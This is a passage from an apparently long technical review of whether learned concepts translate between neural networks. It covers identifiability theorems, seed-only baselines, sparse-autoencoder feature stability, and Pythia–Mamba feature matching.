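Roeder and colleagues also tested limited data by training pairs of networks on a small image collection to match the top of a picture to its bottom. The two networks' activations became more linearly similar as the training set grew and as the hidden layers widened from 64 to 8,192 units. The activations they compared always had 64 numbers, so the width confounder probably doesn't explain the increase with wider layers.

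### Layers and dimensions outside the theorem

The theorem covers only the activation that the output layer reads. Two networks can compute the same final activation in different ways, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes extending the theorem to earlier layers as an open problem. When Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, the models' last layers were more strongly correlated than any of three earlier layers. Translation experiments often use middle layers, as Sadeghi and Becker did, where the theorem offers no guarantee.

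The derivation also needs activations of equal length, which the four sizes of GPT-2 do not have. Marconato and colleagues proved a weaker result without this requirement or the diversity condition: equal predictions fix, up to an invertible linear map, only the part of the activation that affects the output. For example, suppose A's activation has three numbers, but the vectors g(y) differ only in the first two. The third number never affects a prediction, so another model can make the same predictions without it, or can replace it with any nonlinear function of the input. A probe that reads only the part that affects the output will translate, while one that relies on the rest may not.

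The "all or none" in Marconato and colleagues' title means that a concept is linear either in all models with the same predictions or in none of them. For example, suppose a linear probe on A's activation for a text gives the same odds of "yes" and "no" as A itself gives when the text is followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" If the probe and the answer involve only the part of the activation that affects outputs, every model with the same predictions has such a probe. Whether a concept is linearly readable in this sense therefore depends on the predicted distribution, not on the network that computes it. The proof requires the models to share a vocabulary of tokens. Marconato and colleagues conjecture that a version holds for the tokens that two vocabularies have in common.

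### Nearly equal predictions are not enough

Separately trained models almost never make exactly the same predictions. The usual measure of the difference is the KL divergence, the average of log(p_A(y|x)/p_B(y|x)) over outputs y drawn from model A. Ordinary training on text reduces the KL divergence between the text's distribution and the model's. Nielsen and colleagues proved that a small KL divergence between two models does not imply a nearly linear relation between the two models' representations.

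In one construction, the inputs form clusters, and each cluster lies near the vector g(y) of its correct label. A second model rearranges the clusters and moves the label vectors with them. Every input is still closest to its own label's vector, but the labels have different neighbours, and no linear map undoes the rearrangement. Longer label vectors make both models more certain. As the length increased from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the KL divergence between the two models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two sets of activations exactly, stayed at about 0.001.

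The trouble arises because the derivation uses logarithms of probability ratios, which can differ greatly for outputs that hardly ever occur. Suppose A gives the label "spaceship" a probability of one in a million for a picture of a cat, and B gives it one in a billion. That adds only about 0.000006 to the KL divergence, but it shifts the logarithm in step 1 by 6.9.

Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in trained networks. They trained the same image classifier twice, with two-dimensional activations and ten classes. In one run trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other between cars and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between the two runs' activations was only 0.55. The KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, which isn't small, so this is better evidence that activations can differ between equally good models than between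 models with nearly identical predictions. Two dimensions are also very few for ten classes. On a synthetic task, wider networks learned more similar distributions and activations.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee based on a different measure of closeness, the average squared difference between two models' logits. Logits are the scores f(x)·g(y) before the model converts them to probabilities. If the average squared difference is small enough, the two models' final activations are close to linearly related. If a linear probe reads a concept exactly in model A, some linear probe also reads it in model B, with an error of at most a constant times that difference.

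KL divergence bounds the squared logit difference only when every probability is at least some floor τ, and the bound is then 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. For a KL divergence of 0.001, the bound on the squared logit difference would be at least about 23,000.

The gap also matters in practice. Nielsen and colleagues trained a teacher network to recognise 33 classes of birds along with attributes such as crest colour. Student networks with the same architecture then learned from the teacher's class predictions on the same kind of images. Students trained to minimise the KL divergence classified the birds at least as well as the teacher, but linear probes for the attributes scored barely above the 3% expected from guessing. Students trained to minimise the absolute differences between their logits and the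 teacher's came within 17 percentage points of the teacher on the attributes.

The information about attributes was presumably in the relative scores of unlikely classes, to which KL divergence gives little weight. This is a hard case because the teacher had labels for the attributes and the students did not, whereas any language model would probably learn sentiment from the text itself. Still, it shows that two networks can have the same architecture, similar training images and good predictions without sharing their linear concepts.

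### The Linear Representation Transferability hypothesis

The theorems therefore do not guarantee a linear map between the middle layers of real models. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, conjecture that one exists anyway if the two models share a tokenizer and learned from the same dataset. They propose that, for some layer in each model, a matrix and an offset approximately convert the first model's activations into the second's on all inputs of the kind the dataset covers.

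They explain the hypothesis with a universal space of features. Each input activates a few features from a common list, with certain strengths, and the weighted sum of those features is a vector u(x). No model has room for the whole space, so each keeps a linear projection of it:

h_A = P_A u(x) + b_A and h_B = P_B u(x) + b_B.

The map from A to B reverses P_A as far as possible with the pseudoinverse P_A⁺, then applies P_B. Its linear part is M = P_B P_A⁺, and the offsets follow.

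The derivation assumes that both models activate the same features with the same strengths on every input, which is most of what a translation experiment is meant to test. P_A also cannot be fully reversed, because A discards part of the universal space. Suppose u(x) holds sentiment, formality and topic, and A keeps sentiment and formality while B keeps formality and topic. The derived map from A to B gets formality right but sets topic to zero. If formal texts tend to be about certain topics, a fitted map can guess the topic from the formality, but it cannot recover it. The relation is exact for every u(x) only when B keeps nothing that A discards.

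Bello and colleagues require only an approximate relation and deliberately don't specify how close it must be, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Experiments have tested it on models of different sizes. If the hypothesis is right, directions survive some changes of substrate when the training data match, but it makes no prediction for models that learned from different text.

### Natural latents

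Under linear identifiability, every direction in one model's representation has a counterpart in the other's, whether or not it is meaningful. Wentworth and Lorell's theory instead specifies which concepts are sure to carry over between two agents, Alice and Bob. Each agent explains its observations with latent variables, which are quantities it infers rather than observes directly.

Let X₁ and X₂ be two observations, such as the detailed states of two distant regions of a gas at equilibrium. Bob's variables are guaranteed to determine Alice's variable only if it meets two conditions.

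- **Mediation:** once she knows the variable, X₁ tells her nothing more about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** she can work out the variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions. You can measure it from either region alone, and given the temperature, the positions of the molecules in one region are unrelated to those in the other. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both a natural latent.

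Bob's variables also have to satisfy mediation, so everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through them. This includes Alice's variable, because she can read it from either observation, so Bob's variables determine it. The conditions are also necessary. Bob could satisfy mediation trivially by memorising either X₁ or X₂, and Alice's variable is a function of his in both cases only if each observation determines it.

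The result tolerates small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. Given the second batch, an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty remains about the majority side of the first. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority side to within about 0.12 bits.

The theorem requires the agents to make the same predictions only about X₁ and X₂, so it might apply to two language models trained on different text, provided that they learned to make the same predictions about those observations. As stated, the theorem requires this agreement to be exact. To apply the theorem, a researcher would also have to show that the variables encoded in the second model's activations satisfy mediation, which nothing in ordinary training ensures.

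The theory guarantees that some function maps Bob's variable to Alice's, but that function need not be linear. If Bob's model encodes temperature only in a complicated nonlinear way, a linear probe may read it poorly. The guarantee covers temperature but not the position of one molecule, because the other region contains no information about that position. Under linear identifiability, by contrast, both would translate if A's final activation encoded them linearly.

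### Theories in which the data differ

A theory that allowed different training data would be more useful for separating the effects of substrate and data. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) comes closest to a full proof. It analyses deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Under the paper's assumptions, any layer of one trained network matches any layer of another up to rotation and overall scale. The networks may differ in depth, initial weights and width, as long as each is wide enough to express the correct answer.

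The result is surprising because these networks have infinitely many perfect solutions. One layer can stretch its output and the next can undo the stretch, which changes the activations but not the function the network computes. Ziyin and Chuang argue that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random samples of the data, favours solutions with small gradients. Among the perfect solutions, this leaves only those whose activations agree up to rotation and scale.

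In their proof, the two networks learn from "different data" only in the sense that network A sees each example x as Z_A x and network B sees it as Z_B x, where Z_A and Z_B are invertible matrices. Both learn to predict the same target y. Every example in one training set therefore has a counterpart in the other that contains exactly the same information. They offer this as a model of pictures and captions, but a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, so no invertible matrix connects the two.

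Ziyin and Chuang show that the match is no longer perfect when each network's inputs contain features that the other never sees and those features affect the targets. Transforming the targets also breaks the perfect match. This is a problem for language models because their targets are the next tokens of the text, so new text changes both the inputs and the targets. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in training language models, breaks the match too.

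Each layer of a linear network is a linear function of the input, so if no layer discards information, an unrestricted linear map between two such networks exists even before training. The theorem adds only that the map is a rotation, which is a stronger property than most translation experiments require.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* proposes a model that allows training sets to differ more. Each input has a short list of attributes that is the same for all models. The strength of each attribute, the direction that encodes it and the amount of noise depend on the architecture and the training data. When the noise and the overlap between directions are small, inputs that share many attributes are close together in every model, although larger distances may differ between models.

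The theory predicts more noise for rarer inputs, and similarity between language models and text-embedding models was higher for common English words. The difference between models was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as with ordinary sampling error, so a word that is 100 times more common would have a tenth of the noise. But the theory assumes that all networks recognise the same attributes. If a network's training data contained no chemistry, the theory can treat its representation of a solvent as extremely noisy, but it cannot explain what the network would represent instead.

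Other work studies narrower changes. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) examines these two factors analytically in linear networks and by simulation in nonlinear ones. Shi and colleagues' framework treats data distribution, sample size, model class, objective and training procedure as separate conditions of learning. Their theorems vary the training procedure and the objective, and several of the predictions failed on trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions. None of these results shows that a concept must be preserved when the training text comes from another source.

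### Why success on the same data is weak evidence

When two models make the same predictions, the form of their output implies that a linear map translates between their final layers, so natural and arbitrary concepts would both translate. Suppose, for illustration, that training on the same data makes a natural concept translate 95% of the time and an arbitrary one 90%. A successful translation then multiplies the odds that the concept is natural by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which barely changes them.

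A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis can reply that these theorems do not apply to the experiments. Real models differ in their predictions, and researchers usually translate directions between middle layers, which the theorems do not cover. The bird classifiers show that networks can predict well without sharing linear concepts. If sentiment translates well between the middle layers of two language models, then something other than what the theorems describe made the models agree.

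This reply is largely right, so experiments that train networks on the same data are worth doing. They can show that ordinary training favours similar solutions in different networks, though not whether a shared concept comes from the world or from the corpus.

The defender could add that the hypothesis implies that data determines concepts, because the world shapes the data. That is reasonable for a concept such as temperature, which affects almost any text about heat. But the hypothesis still predicts that the concept will survive a change of corpus, and researchers can test this directly by comparing models trained on disjoint corpora.

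Comparing directions within one pair of models would also make a same-data result more informative. Researchers could use the same map to translate random directions along which the activations vary as much as they do along the concept direction. They could then test how well each imported probe reproduces its original scores on new inputs. If sentiment does no better than the random directions, its success reflects a general similarity between the two models. If it does clearly better, the models match more closely on sentiment than general similarity would explain.

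## Experiments that change only the random seed

If a concept fails to translate between two networks whose training differed only in random seed, it is unlikely to translate between networks that differ more.

### What a seed changes

A new seed usually changes both the initial weights and the order of the training text. EleutherAI has released six Pythia models of 160 million weights that separate the two effects. According to the model card for *pythia 160m seed1*, three of them change only the order of the data and the other three change only the initial weights. The runs with new initial weights are the stricter test of substrate.

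New initial weights scramble the coordinates because a transformer's main activation has no natural orientation. Each layer reads this activation, h, through a matrix W_in and adds its result back through another matrix, W_out. Take any rotation Q, and replace h with Qh, W_in with W_in Qᵀ and W_out with Q W_out. Since QᵀQ is the identity,

(W_in Qᵀ)(Qh) = W_in h.

The layer receives exactly the same numbers as before, and its output rotates along with everything else. Making the same replacement throughout the network changes the weights and activations but not the predictions (normalisation layers complicate this slightly). Every trained transformer therefore has infinitely many equivalent rotated versions.

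Random initial weights usually favour no orientation of the activation space, and neither does plain gradient descent. The seed in effect picks one, so the 17th coordinate in one run has no particular relation to the 17th in another, even though the number of layers, the attention mechanism and the other operations stay the same. A probe moved between runs without a map between their coordinates would fail even if the two networks differed only in orientation. This symmetry doesn't show that two runs do differ only in orientation, because the second could have found a different solution.

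The coordinates are not completely arbitrary. The Adam optimiser scales the update of each weight separately, which may give the original coordinates a special role. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each coordinate of one model with the most correlated coordinate of another, then measured the correlation on new sentences. It averaged 0.30 for two Pythia-160M models with different seeds. Across all their pairs of models, most of them from different families, the average was 0.27, and it fell only to 0.25 when they rotated one model's activations at random. In Pythia models that differed only in seed, the advantage of the original coordinates over rotated ones grew from about 0.003 before training to 0.014 at the end. Individual coordinates therefore recur a little more than chance would explain, but translating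 between the models still requires a map.

### Do two runs make the same predictions?

The theorem of Roeder and colleagues implies a linear map between the final layers of two runs that make identical predictions, but the predictions of real runs are far from identical. Van der Wal and colleagues compared Pythia runs with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They measured how often runs with different seeds chose the same answer to multiple-choice questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement reached about 0.5 early in training and stayed there.

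Accuracy varied much less between seeds, except that seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model had sudden jumps in training loss and finished with clearly worse accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, including sentiment and topic, and found similar results across seeds. Each run had its own probes, so this shows only that every run encodes the information, which is necessary before anyone can test whether a concept translates.

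In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) computed the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of runs from five of the ten seeds at each size, using 4,662 tokens of text. The runs went through four phases over the 143,000 training steps.

1. Until about step 16, all runs give every token nearly the same probability, so they differ little.
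2. From step 16 to 256 they become much more similar, as each learns how common every token is.
3. From step 256 to about 2,000 they move apart, as each starts to use the preceding words in its own way.
4. After that they slowly become more similar again. Larger models do so faster, and the smallest hardly do so at all.

In the third phase, the runs become less similar even as they all get better at predicting text. Their close agreement just before this phase is weak evidence of shared concepts, because the models have learned little beyond word frequencies by then. Similarity between two networks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well each has learned its task.

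At the end of training, runs agree well on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they disagree more than they did before training began. The five seeds include seed 3, one of the two unstable runs at the largest size, so the results may understate how much stable runs of that size converge.

### Do their activations match?

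In an early study, *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared 25 copies of BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words. They proposed that two networks count as perfectly similar if some smooth, reversible function, linear or not, converts one's activations into the other's. They trained a small reversible neural network to find this function and compared the result with several linear methods.

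The most direct test replaced the final activation of one BERT with the converted activation of another, and the first BERT then finished the task. Both models had received further training on that task. On a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 76% when the reversible network converted the activation and 37%, barely above guessing, when linear regression did. On film-review sentiment, the figures were 74% and 54%, with guessing at 50%.

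The linear fit was probably poor, so its failure is weak evidence that a change of seed alone prevents linear translation. Least squares has the smallest squared error of any linear map on the data used to fit it, yet on two of the three datasets another linear method came much closer to the target on exactly those data. A trained classifier's class scores are also a linear function of its last activation, so a linear map that transferred only those scores would have kept most of the accuracy. The nonlinear result is still evidence that the runs share information.

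Ren and colleagues also found that the runs differed more in later layers. After mapping, the distance between two runs was about 0.02 in the first six layers and rose to more than 0.06 by the twelfth. Further training on a task doubled the largest distance to 0.12 and left the early layers almost unchanged. A seed baseline measured in one layer therefore can't be used for another layer.

Linear maps have done better in more recent work. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine Pythia-70M runs that differ only in seed. An autoencoder trained on one run usually failed on the others, and in most layers its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average activation. After a single rotation, fitted by Procrustes, it explained 85 to 99% of the variance. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. This is consistent with the runs learning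 matching representations in arbitrary orientations, although a test of the whole rotation could easily miss a preference as slight as the one de Varda and colleagues measured.

Good reconstruction is a weaker result than it seems, because much of it could come from matching the mean and covariance of the activations. McCann ran a control on small transformers that process bracket sequences, feeding the autoencoder random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The autoencoder explained 94 to 98% of the variance in the noise, compared with 98 to 99% for rotated activations from another seed.

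A stricter measure is how closely each feature's responses to the same tokens match in both runs. In Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's responses in the two runs was below 0.08 without the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 with it. The rotation clearly captures a real correspondence between the runs, but it leaves much of the behaviour of individual features unexplained.

To test steering, McCann took directions for sentiment, names and the size of numbers from one run and added them unchanged to the others. This disturbed the other runs' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as it disturbed the original run's. McCann treats this as support for rotating the directions before adding them to another run. But the result shows only that the runs' coordinates differ, and we can't tell from the size of a disturbance whether the text became more positive.

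None of these studies transfers a probe for a labelled concept from one seed to another and compares it with the target model's own probe, which Sadeghi and Becker did between different companies' models. That experiment would take little compute, since the fifty Pythia runs are public.

### When the measuring tool has its own seed

Some tools for finding concepts, such as sparse autoencoders, are themselves neural networks with random initial weights. Two autoencoders trained from different initial weights can find different concepts in the same language model.

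Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the autoencoder's seed. They matched features between the two autoencoders to maximize average similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 30% of features were shared for autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for those with 32,000 features on Pythia-160M.

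Features without a match were often interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature in the other autoencoder responded to short fragments inside longer words. Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one still had no match in the other eight.

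Paulo and Belrose found that when two autoencoders are trained on the same language model with different random seeds, no more than 30% of their features match. A 30% match between autoencoders trained on two different models therefore does not by itself show that the models share few concepts. The right comparison is with the match between two autoencoders trained on the first model.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, investigated what happens to the missing features. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the initial weights, and counted how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features returned in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% in at most 5%. (These shares aren't comparable with the 30% and 42%, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors and let several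 features match the same one.)

They attribute this to the different ways autoencoders can divide the same region of activation space. Suppose a model represents hue as a circle in a plane. One autoencoder may learn features for red, green and blue, and another for yellow, cyan and magenta. Each feature is 60° from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so under the 0.7 rule the two autoencoders have no feature in common. Both sets still span the same plane, and either can describe any hue.

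Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of them confined to a plane. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 almost always reappeared. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one autoencoder's unstable features described a second autoencoder's unstable features nearly as well as the second's own main directions did. The region spanned by these features has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so some overlap is inevitable. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that the artificial example doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

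Unstable features contribute less to the model's predictions. Deleting four times as many of them as stable features did less damage. Unstable features respond more often to surface patterns such as punctuation or word fragments, while stable features respond more often to phrases and groups of related meanings. Changing the autoencoder's seed is therefore least likely to disturb the broader concepts that interest most experimenters.

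The share of unstable features also depends on the autoencoder's design. The main experiment used a type that keeps a fixed number of features active. An older type, which penalises the total activity of its features, had fewer than 1% unstable features in the same GPT-2 layer, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

A shared seed can also produce false agreement. Paulo and Belrose report that the autoencoders in Gemma Scope, a public collection, all started from the same initial weights, which probably inflated an earlier study's matches between layers. The same may have happened in McCann's experiment. Before any rotation, the decoder vectors of autoencoders trained on different Pythia runs had an average best cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. If the runs differ by a random rotation, the best match among 4,096 unrelated vectors in 512 dimensions should be about 0.16. Shared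 initial weights would explain the higher similarity if training changed them little.

Simpler tools mostly avoid the problem. A difference of averages doesn't use a random seed, and logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution. Researchers who need an autoencoder can train it on one model and use a map to transfer it to the other, as Chen and colleagues did.

### What failure and success would mean

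If a concept failed to translate between two runs with the same architecture and data, nobody could claim that it is independent of substrate, that it survives a change of architecture, or that any learner would find it. The initial weights seem to be the part of the substrate least likely to matter, and changing them would already have changed the concept.

For the failure to count as genuine, the second run's own probe must work and the map must succeed on other concepts. The result should also hold for several pairs of runs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) tested five Pythia-410M runs for a simple algorithm that depends on the order of names in a sentence. With a flexible nonlinear map, the researchers found it in only four. They suspect that the map for the fifth trained badly. The five runs also included both of the unstable ones. Someone who had examined only the fifth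 run could have reported that the model lacked the algorithm.

Successful translation between seeds shows only that the concept direction isn't an accident of one run's coordinates or starting point. The two runs share an architecture, so both may have the concept because it is easy for transformers to represent. The result also leaves open whether the concept comes from the corpus or from the world, as does any success on shared documents.

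### The seed baseline

Seed experiments mainly show how much translation suffers when nothing of interest has changed. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, used this idea to test similarity scores. They started with the last layer of BERT, on which a sentiment probe was 80% accurate, and deleted directions one at a time, beginning with those along which the activations varied least. They counted the damage as detectable once the remaining activations differed from the originals by more than the activations of two networks trained from different seeds differ from each other.

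| Score | Directions deleted before the damage is detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Best rotation (Procrustes) | about 85% | 70% |
| Weighted canonical correlation | about 55% | 75% |

A change could therefore remove more than half of the probe's above-chance accuracy and still be no larger, as measured by CKA, than a change of seed. The weighted canonical correlation was more sensitive here, but in another comparison it was too sensitive to the seed. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two runs than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same run. A baseline for translatability should use the translated probe or steering direction itself.

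The baseline also needs more than one pair of runs. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) describes ten runs for each of three training objectives, which gives 45 pairs per objective. Each run appears in nine of these pairs, so the pairs are not independent measurements. Two unstable runs among ten, as in the largest PolyPythias models, would affect 17 of the 45 pairs. The researchers therefore estimated their uncertainty by leaving out one run at a time. They then compared the similarity between runs with the same objective to the similarity between runs with different objectives.

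The same comparison works for other changes. One study comparing a transformer with Mamba, a recurrent architecture, includes a pair of transformers that differ only in seed. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) extends the approach to models trained on different languages. A study that compares two architectures needs a seed-only baseline for each, since one may vary more from run to run than the other.

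Each concept also needs its own baseline, because runs agree less on rare words than on common ones. For example, if a probe for a rare disease keeps 70% of its performance when transferred between two seeds and 68% when transferred between two architectures, the change of architecture accounts for a loss of 2 points. An experimenter who instead used a 95% baseline measured for sentiment would attribute a 27-point loss to the architecture and wrongly conclude that the concept depends heavily on it.

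## Experiments that change the architecture and keep the data

Unlike a new random seed, replacing a transformer with a recurrent network changes the structure of the computation. Comparing two such networks trained on the same text is the most direct test of whether concepts depend on substrate. Several public language models make this comparison possible because their developers trained them on the Pile with the same tokenizer as Pythia.

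### How three architectures carry information between words

Transformers, Mamba and RWKV all keep an activation for each token, and each layer adds its output to that activation. They differ in how information about earlier tokens reaches the activation.

Each attention layer in a transformer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with that token's own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, converts the matches into weights that sum to 1, and uses those weights to average the values. The layer can access a name from a thousand words back as directly as the previous word, but the model has to store the keys and values of every token. *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) puts this storage at 512 KiB per token for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, or 2 GiB for a text of 4,096 tokens.

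Mamba is a state-space model. Each layer has a state s of fixed size, which it updates at every token i:

s_i = a_i ∘ s_{i−1} + b_i,

where ∘ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The layer computes a_i and b_i from its current input, so one word can leave the state almost intact (a near 1) while another clears part of it (a near 0). If an entry of a stayed at 0.9, 12% of what that part of the state held would remain after 20 tokens. Mamba also has a short convolution, which mixes each token's input with the inputs of the three tokens before it.

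RWKV is a recurrent model that averages the values of all tokens so far, with weights that depend on each token's key and fade with age. A layer can update this average from running totals, so it doesn't need to store the tokens. In the RWKV model of about 7 billion parameters that Kotama and colleagues used, the recurrent state takes up 64 KiB per layer, or 2 MiB in all, however long the text. That is about a thousandth of what the Pythia model stores for 4,096 tokens.

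A transformer can look up an earlier word when it becomes relevant, whereas Mamba and RWKV must already have the information in their state. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) saw a possible effect of this in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* when they asked models to recall which item a prompt had paired with a given key. Mamba-1.4B answered 46% of 24 such questions correctly and the transformer Pythia-1.4B answered 54%, although Mamba did far better on 24 simple questions (92% against 46%). The samples are small, but other researchers have documented the same weakness in state-space models.

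### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, using sparse autoencoders to find features in both. The two models were trained on the Pile, use the same tokenizer and have 768-dimensional activations. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, because each Pythia layer contains two processing steps that Mamba merges into one.

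Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on every layer of each model. They ran both models on the same million tokens of web text and recorded how strongly each feature responded to each token. For each Pythia feature, they correlated its responses with those of every Mamba feature across all layers and kept the highest correlation. Because the method compares responses rather than directions, it doesn't need a linear map.

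Pythia features had an average correlation of 0.74 with their closest Mamba matches, and more than 30% had a match with a correlation above 0.95. These correlations are too high to be due to chance. Over a million tokens, two unrelated features would typically correlate at about 0.001, and the best chance match among Mamba's 590,000 features would correlate at about 0.005 (somewhat more for features that rarely activate). Wang and colleagues found almost no similarity when they matched individual neurons instead of autoencoder features.

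The average still falls 0.26 short of a perfect match, and much of that shortfall has causes other than architecture. To measure how much, Wang and colleagues ran two further comparisons. The first used a second set of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model, and the second used another Pythia model trained with a different seed. Each row of the table includes the differences in the row above it and adds one more.

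| What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder seed | 0.81 |
| Autoencoder seed and model seed | 0.76 |
| Autoencoder seed, model seed and architecture | 0.74 |

If the losses add up, the autoencoders account for 0.19 of the shortfall, the model's seed for 0.05 and the architecture for 0.02. Without the two baselines, one could easily attribute the whole 0.26 to the difference between Mamba and a transformer.

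### How much the 0.02 gap means

The small gap is good evidence that most features of Pythia don't depend on attention, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The baseline comparison used only one other Pythia model, and the similarity between two Pythia models might vary by 0.02 depending on the pair of seeds.

The search was also biased towards Mamba. A Pythia feature could match any feature in Mamba's 24 layers but only those in the second Pythia's 12 layers. The best match among twice as many candidates tends to score higher, so the true gap could be larger than 0.02. Restricting the search to every second layer of Mamba would make the two figures comparable.

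Subtracting the baseline still leaves differences besides architecture. Different teams trained Mamba and Pythia, so their training procedures may differ in ways that those of two Pythia runs do not. Mamba also uses one table of word vectors both to read and to predict tokens, while Pythia has a separate table for each.

An average can also hide large losses. A gap of 0.02 could mean that every feature's correlation falls by 0.02, or that 80% of features lose nothing and the other 20% fall by 0.10. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted the two correlations for each feature. The difference was close to zero for more than 60% of Pythia features and between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90%. A change of architecture should not make a feature match better than a change of seed alone does, so the positive differences probably come from noise in the matching and the larger number of candidates. Noise may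 also explain some of the negative differences.

### Simple features match best

The features with correlations near 1 mostly respond to a single token, such as a word ending, digit or punctuation mark. Two models that receive the same tokens can easily have matching features for an opening bracket. Untrained networks also retain some information about their input tokens, so some of these matches may involve little learning. Wang and colleagues did not include an untrained model, which would have shown how many do.

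To test the pattern, they had GPT-4o rate the complexity of each feature from 1 to 5, based on the ten passages that activated it most. GPT-4o gave a 1 to a feature for a single token, a 3 to one for website addresses, and a 4 to one for return statements in code. Few features received a 5, the rating for a broad theme such as togetherness. More complex features tended to have lower best correlations, both between Pythia and Mamba and between the two Pythia models. Most complex features had a best correlation between 0.3 and 0.8. Features with a best correlation below about 0.2 usually had no clear meaning.

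The correlation between two features can be lower even when the models share a concept. For example, both features may respond to legal language, but one more strongly to contracts and the other to court rulings. This also happens between models that differ only in their random seed, so subtracting the seed baseline removes much of the effect.

The high average nonetheless reflects tokens and word fragments more than the concepts most people who study translation care about. Sentiment and truthfulness are closer to the complex end of the scale, so the gap among complex features is the relevant figure for them, rather than the average over all 295,000.

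Matched features also occurred at similar relative depths. Features in layer 3 of Pythia usually had their best matches around layer 6 of Mamba, and features in layer 10 had theirs around layer 20. Researchers running a translation experiment could use this pattern to choose layers in advance instead of trying every pair.

### The same algorithm, one token late

Wang and colleagues also examined how the two models use information. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, a good prediction for the next word is "Lovelace". Transformers make such predictions with an induction circuit, which consists mainly of two attention heads. One head records, at the position of "Lovelace", that the previous word was "Ada". At the second "Ada", the other head finds that position and copies "Lovelace".

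Mamba has no attention heads, so Wang and colleagues looked for what it uses instead. They replaced one internal signal at a time with the same signal from a run on a text where a different word followed the first "Ada", and measured how far the score (the logit) of the correct word fell. Replacing the state in layer 17 lowered it by 8 to 10, compared with at most about 2 for any other layer.

In that layer, the short convolution combines "Ada" with "Lovelace", and the state stores the pair until the model retrieves it at the second "Ada". This is much the same algorithm as in a transformer, except that Mamba writes the pair into the state one token late. Replacing the state's input at the token after "Lovelace" lowered the score by 9 to 17, while replacing it at "Lovelace" had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one motif. They found it again in a task about which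 of two people receives a gift. They don't know why the delay occurs, since the convolution could combine the two words without it.

The delay could affect translation because a linear map normally pairs two models' activations at the same token. If information about a word became available one token later in one model than in the other, the map could fail even though both models had the information. Whether the delay in Mamba's state has this effect is unknown. The autoencoders take as input the activations passed between layers, which have the same form in both architectures, so the feature comparison omits the state, the part of Mamba least like a transformer.

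Wang and colleagues repeated the feature comparison with RWKV-169M and obtained similar results, with slightly lower correlations. They suggest that autoencoder training could explain the lower correlations, and they do not conclude that RWKV is less similar to a transformer than Mamba is. The agreement among these three designs may not extend to every architecture, since Fu and colleagues found that the LSTM, an older recurrent network, failed to encode number structure that their other models learned.

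### A 99.98% match without a baseline

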